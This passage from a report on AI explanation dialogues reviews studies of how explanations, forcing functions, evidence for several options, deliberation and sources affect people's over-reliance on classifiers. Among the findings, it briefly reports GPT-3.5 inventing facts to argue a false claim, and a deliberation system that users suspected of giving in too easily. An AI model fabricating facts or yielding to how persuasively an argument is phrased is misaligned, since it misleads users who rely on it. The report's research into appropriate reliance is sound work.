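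Participants learned something about the classifier, but less than they thought. On average, they correctly predicted its output in 2.85 of the eight questions with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The test was demanding because most questions asked for one of five risk bands, but participants' answers were only about one band off on average.

Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the understanding they gain from explanations. The results are stronger evidence that people were overconfident than that explanations made them so. The online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42 points. The study didn't test understanding before the explanations, so the increase may partly reflect real learning.

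Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings only when a moderator was present. The online participants spent less time on the task, and they became more modest only after seeing their scores. In an explanation dialogue, users usually ask questions without having to explain anything back or take a test, so they may leave as overconfident as they began.

Easy access to answers might make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, especially if they see the source as an authority. Both effects could occur in a chat that answers in seconds, but the essay only raises them as possibilities and does not test them on classifiers. The lending study does not show whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions,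 because its participants never chose whom to lend to.

### When people notice how little they understand

Asking questions can make people less sure that they understand. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm, never put into use, for predicting Austrian job-seekers' chances of employment. The other half considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Participants could question a researcher for half an hour, and for the second 15 minutes they had a list of typical questions to help them. They then voted for or against adopting the system.

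At the start, only four of the 24 said they did not understand the system well. After the questions and the vote, four people rated their understanding higher than before, six rated it lower, and most of the others gave the same rating. Nine people became more confident in their decision, but they were not generally the people who rated their understanding higher.

One job-seeker's rating fell sharply. This participant voted against the employment algorithm and explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The participant had also wanted to know how the researcher would have voted. An employment counsellor who at first found the algorithm convincing came to feel that something was missing and also voted against it.

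A lower rating can thus reflect closer scrutiny. Schmude and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt they understood less even though they had learned more, probably because they had become aware of what they did not know. A high rating can also be weak evidence of understanding. One retired participant based theirs on television programmes about AI.

Participants could ask anything, and about 50 of their nearly 400 questions concerned errors, limitations or reliability. They asked some of these before they had seen the list. One person asked how quickly a wearer could tell the wristband that a supposed fall was a false alarm.

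The researchers did not test what participants knew, and they had no comparison group that voted without asking questions. Deciding whether to adopt a system also differs from judging one of its decisions. A person could sensibly vote for an employment algorithm that is usually right and still reject its prediction for a particular job-seeker.

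## What would let an explanation dialogue expose a mistake?

For someone judging a single decision, a convincing answer is evidence that the classifier is right only if right decisions produce convincing answers more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, which gives how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes this exact. Let p be the share of the classifier's decisions that are right, a the share of right decisions for which the system's answer convinces the user, and b the same share for wrong decisions. After a convincing answer, the chance that the decision is right is

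pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a classifier is right 70 percent of the time, and its answers convince users in 90 percent of those cases. How strongly a convincing answer indicates that the classifier is right then depends on how often its answers also convince users when it is wrong.

| Answers convince users when the decision is right | And when it is wrong | Chance it is right after a convincing answer | After an unconvincing answer |
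|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |

In the first row, a convincing answer raises the chance that the decision is right from 70 percent to only 72. Even after an unconvincing answer, the decision is more likely right than wrong, so the best policy is to ignore the answers and accept everything. In a task with two classes, a user who accepts the decision only when convinced, and picks the other class otherwise, will be right 69 percent of the time, slightly less often than one who accepts every decision without asking. With the answers in the second row, the same policy is right 84 percent of the time.

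Asking more questions may not help. The answers in the beer dialogue all come from the same tree, so a user who finds one convincing will probably find the next convincing for the same reason. If the answers always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 72 percent after the fifth. If each answer were instead convincing independently of the others, at the rates in the first row, five convincing answers would raise the chance to 81 percent.

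### Answers that users can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare two explanations that highlight text. In the first, an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the user can verify the answer. In the second, an AI says a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but goes on to call the film terrible, which the user can't tell from the highlighted words.

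Fok and Weld also list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and check whether people helped by an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and people with the AI's help outperformed both in all five. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

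Users need knowledge of the subject to check an answer, and beer novices lack it. Checking only the stated reason can also mislead them, because a system can give a true and sensible reason for a wrong decision or a bad reason for a right one. For example, the beer study's system called a low hormone level "medium" while explaining a correct diagnosis.

Users cannot verify some decisions at the time they have to make them. For example, whether an applicant will repay a loan depends partly on future events. A dialogue can still expose narrower mistakes, such as a wrong income figure or a job loss missing from the classifier's input.

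For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verification more important than faithfulness. A reason the classifier never used is good enough if the user can see that it proves the answer. A faithful list of a large model's thousands of weights is useless to someone who can't work through it. But they accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can and cannot do.

### What checking costs

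Even a user who could check an answer may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task alone and the risk of following the AI. They tested this with mazes in five studies totalling 731 people. Only one of each maze's four possible exits was reachable, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

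The table gives the estimated drop in over-reliance for each change. The figures appear to be log-odds. If so, a drop of 1.74 would cut the share of wrong suggestions someone follows from half to about 15 percent.

| Change | Maze | Drop in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
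| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path in place of a written one | medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path in place of a written one | hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents in place of 1 cent | hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The most informative comparison is with the written explanation, which gave the same route as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up") and differed only in being more tedious to check. People who got the written version followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

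Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that explanations help more when the task is harder. The evidence for that is weaker, because the intervals for easy, medium and hard mazes overlap considerably. The benefit in hard mazes is well supported, since it appeared again in a later study of 114 people. In the first study, the highlighted path also raised accuracy in hard mazes, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately.

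Nobody followed a wrong suggestion with the version of the explanation that turned the path blue beyond any wall it had crossed. Only 15 people saw this version, and it required a system that could recognise its own illegal moves. Such a system has no reason to recommend an exit reached by those moves.

Checking the AI's suggestions may add little to a participant's bonus. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, someone who checks every suggestion perfectly earns, on average, ten cents per maze more than someone who accepts them all at the high bonus rate, and a fifth of a cent more at the low one. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, three decisions in ten were wrong and a correct answer paid five pence, so perfect checking would have earned an average of 1.5 pence more per applicant. Participants who followed the classifier without much thought may have been using their time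 reasonably.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in many experiments. They suggest that in the study by Bansal and colleagues, judging whether a review was positive was so easy that an explanation saved no work. The law-school questions were hard, but reading the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that an easier explanation would have worked there. In the mazes, every wrong suggestion came with a visible break in the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves caution that feature-importance charts and similar explanations do not necessarily let users determine whether a prediction is true. A chart for a wrongly approved loan can be easy to read and contain nothing that looks wrong.

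### Making users think first

If people skip the checking, a designer can make it harder to skip by using what are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs. They analyzed data from 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI with 75 percent accuracy gave advice with explanations. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to get it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, they saw the advice and explanation at once. One of these also included a note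 whenever the AI's confidence was low.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that success on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled the gain. The three designs did not differ significantly, so clicking a button seems to have worked about as well as committing to an answer.

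People also found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could therefore end up with the one that leads users to miss the most mistakes.

Asking people questions can also make them think. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. For some participants, an AI turned the information behind its classification into a question. These participants recognised flawed statements more often than those who got an ordinary explanation or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, they also felt more need to consult other sources before deciding.

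A question can prompt users to check a statement without giving them the verdict. But this AI was always right, so its questions pointed towards a real flaw or a sound argument. The experiment has the same gap as the beer study, because a classifier that had misread a statement might ask a leading question about the wrong thing. The reported gain was also on flawed statements, and people would catch more of those if they had simply become more suspicious. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice that recommends the technique, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

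### Evidence for more than one answer

In both the ordinary and the forcing designs, the AI defends a single answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with Tim Miller's evaluative AI, which presents evidence on several options. Fok and Weld's mazes illustrate why the difference could matter. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another exit has a shorter one. A user who sees the shortest path to each exit can easily compare them.

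A classifier can supply such evidence through a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a class h and a feature value x, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The ratio compares how common the value is among members of the class with how common it is outside the class. It works like a / b in the example with convincing answers, where a ratio near 1 meant that the answer provided almost no evidence. A positive weight supports the class, and a negative weight counts against it.

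*From Evidence to Decision* tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. For the two groups that saw no prediction, the figures show how often their answers happened to match the model's.

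| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Only the evidence for the hidden prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Showing people evidence for every price made them considerably better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it took no more time. This is one of the clearest improvements in discrimination in any of these experiments. However, people also rejected more of the model's right answers. Even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction had found the right price, showing the evidence would lead to more correct answers only when the model is right less than about 76 percent of the time. With a more accurate model, the plain recommendation would be better unless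 accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that users' decisions did not improve significantly and that users made little use of the evidence. Its system showed evidence only when users asked for it, whereas the house-price system displayed everything from the start. That difference may explain the results. If it does, explanation dialogues could have the same problem, because they usually wait for the user to ask.

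In 2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared five designs among 290 people who decided whether a theme was present in a text. They worked alone, with a recommendation, with a recommendation plus either an explanation or a way to explore other readings, or with evidence and no recommendation. The study found that a design can change how readily people say a theme is present without changing their accuracy.

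Evaluative AI also requires more effort from users, who may prefer a simple recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which proposes the approach, still considers recommendations sensible for decisions at scale. A bank with thousands of applications a day could hardly weigh the evidence for both outcomes in every case.

A language model can write arguments for both sides of a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true and all written to be hard to check. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current ones. Some participants read the model's explanation of its own verdict, which was correct for 78 percent of the claims. Others read one text arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, and others read passages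 from Wikipedia.

| What people saw | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (H − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

With arguments for both sides, people avoided many more of the model's errors but lost much of the benefit when it was right. Sensitivity (d′) was nearly the same with two arguments (0.76) as with one (0.74), so most of the change was in how readily people accepted the model's decision. At the model's 78 percent accuracy, the two columns combine to about 69 percent correct answers with two arguments and about 76 percent with one. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences between the rows mean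 little.

People's comments on their choices show how presenting arguments for both sides can expose a mistake. Sometimes the model failed to argue for the false side. When asked to support a claim about the sale of the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, it wrote that there was more than one. At other times it invented facts. It supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by repeating that ranking, although he ranks fifth. Two-sided arguments work when a false position is harder to defend than a true one, and a model that can invent facts removes much of that difficulty.

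People did at least as well with the passages as with the two arguments, but they needed 2.5 minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with one minute for a single explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages did not save time.

A related design builds the explanation around the user's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would likely give. These explanations improved people's own skill at the task more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing their accuracy. The beer dialogue offers a contrast only with a class the user names, so it cannot correct a misconception the user doesn't ask about. Better skills could help users catch errors later, but learning how the classifier reasons can also teach them its mistakes.

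### Discussing where the two disagree

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and colleagues (2024) let users debate particular reasons with the system. Participants decided whether to admit applicants to a graduate programme. They first set a slider for each feature, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how much it counted for or against admission. They then saw the model's weights beside their own and could discuss any feature in a chat. GPT-3.5 wrote the system's replies from the model's predictions and training data.

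Unlike the beer system, this one could change its mind about a feature. Its new opinion was a weighted average of its old one and the user's:

new opinion = [(1 − U) × model's opinion + S × user's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the model estimates that an applicant's grades add 10 points to the chance of admission, the user thinks they subtract 5, U is 0.2 and S is 0.6. The system then revises its estimate to about 3.6 points. The language model scored S on criteria such as clarity, evidence and logic, so a bad argument could change the estimate more than a good one if it was better phrased. Some participants thought the system gave in too easily, and one wondered whether it had changed its opinion or was merely programmed to seem so.

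The study had 153 participants and used four cases chosen to be hard enough that the model got half of them right. People who deliberated did better than people who gave their own answer and then saw the model's advice with a feature-importance explanation.

| | Advice with explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected right advice | 29% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
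| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |

The increase in rejecting correct advice was not significant, and Ma and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The claim about under-reliance is too strong for a study with about 50 people per group and only two correct AI decisions per person. A rough confidence interval for the change in rejections of correct advice runs from 8 percentage points fewer to 14 more.

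The gain from deliberation also depends on how often the model errs. On ordinary cases, the model is 80 percent accurate. If people accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates on those cases, deliberation would raise their accuracy only from about 64 to 65 percent and take seven times as long. Always following the model would make them 80 percent accurate. A long discussion therefore makes most sense for the cases where the model is least reliable, if those cases can be identified.

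Fifteen of the 48 people who deliberated noticed that the model favoured applicants from the United States over applicants from Asia. One asked, "Why does their country matter?" Users can raise such an objection if they see the reason and know that it's a bad one, even if they don't know whether the applicant should get in.

It is unclear how much the conversation itself contributed. The comparison group also answered first but did not have to judge each feature separately, and making those judgments may have been enough to show people where they disagreed with the model. He et al. found no benefit when their loan dialogue addressed the three features users had named. Those users had said only which features mattered, whereas Ma et al.'s participants had to say which way each feature pushed the decision for a given applicant, which made disagreements easy to see. Ma et al.'s participants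 had also all been through graduate admission, so they had more knowledge to argue from than most people judging a loan.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied outside sources and contradictions in explanations, both of which can reveal a wrong answer. They gave 308 people obscure yes-or-no or either-or questions, each with a language model's answer. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

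| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The negative figures arise because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. The sources were mostly accurate whichever answer they accompanied, so they supported the right answers and contradicted the wrong ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sources widened the gap between a and b. An explanation written to fit the answer can't easily do that.

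Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were more accurate when a wrong explanation contained a contradiction. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that their participants most often caught wrong explanations by noticing contradictions.

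A contradiction in an explanation is very strong evidence of an error, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the classifier is right. If a classifier is right 70 percent of the time and a quarter of its wrong explanations contradict themselves, an explanation without a contradiction raises the chance that the classifier is right only to 76 percent. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to catch.

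In the same experiment, people who saw neither an explanation nor sources wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65 percent of wrong answers. With an explanation, they wanted to ask about only 28 percent, nearly the same share as for right answers. An explanation can therefore discourage the questions that could expose a mistake. Sources discouraged fewer of these questions, and people wanted to follow up on 47 percent of wrong answers and 34 percent of right ones.

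A classifier's dialogue could offer sources too, such as a brewers' guide to beer styles or the lab report with a patient's hormone levels. These sources would have to be independent of the classifier, because a chart of its own training data would probably repeat whatever caused its mistake.

### Accuracy, confidence and the second most likely class

Participants in the beer study wanted to know the probability of the prediction and the second most probable diagnosis, and the researchers' list of critical questions included one about the classifier's accuracy. Each of these can be more useful than another explanation.

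Bayes' rule starts from the classifier's accuracy. The basketball classifier was right 54 percent of the time, so a weakly informative answer, like those in the first row of this section's opening table, would raise the chance that its decision was right to only 57 percent. Users who knew this would have had good reason to ask for better evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. The accuracy figure should be for the class in question, as the thyroid case showed.

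The classifier's confidence is more specific, because it can differ from one beer to the next. It must match how often the classifier is right at each confidence level. A tree grown until every path ends in a single class would give 100 percent confidence for every beer. Confidence also helps least with the most dangerous errors. In the loan experiment, the classifier had high confidence in two of its three wrong decisions, and a user who saw that would have been even less likely to question them. Buçinca and colleagues found that telling people the AI was unsure made no significant difference to how well people did.

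Naming the second most likely class tells the user which alternative to ask about. If a classifier puts a beer at 48 percent Blanche and 45 percent Porter, the user can ask what separates those two instead of guessing which of seven styles to ask about. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, one group answering law-school logic questions saw the AI's probability for every option, while another saw an expert's explanation of its answer. The study's subtitle, *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, suggests that results from such questions may not apply to beers or loans.

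The dialogue could then tell the user which measurement would have changed the decision if it had been slightly different. The accuracy of the measuring tool, which one participant in the beer task asked about, matters most when a value is close to a boundary. The invented bank from the start of this report turned down an applicant who earned 1,990 euros a month, when 2,000 would have been enough. If the system pointed this out, the applicant could quickly check a payslip without knowing anything about banking, and would discover the mistake if it showed 2,090 euros.
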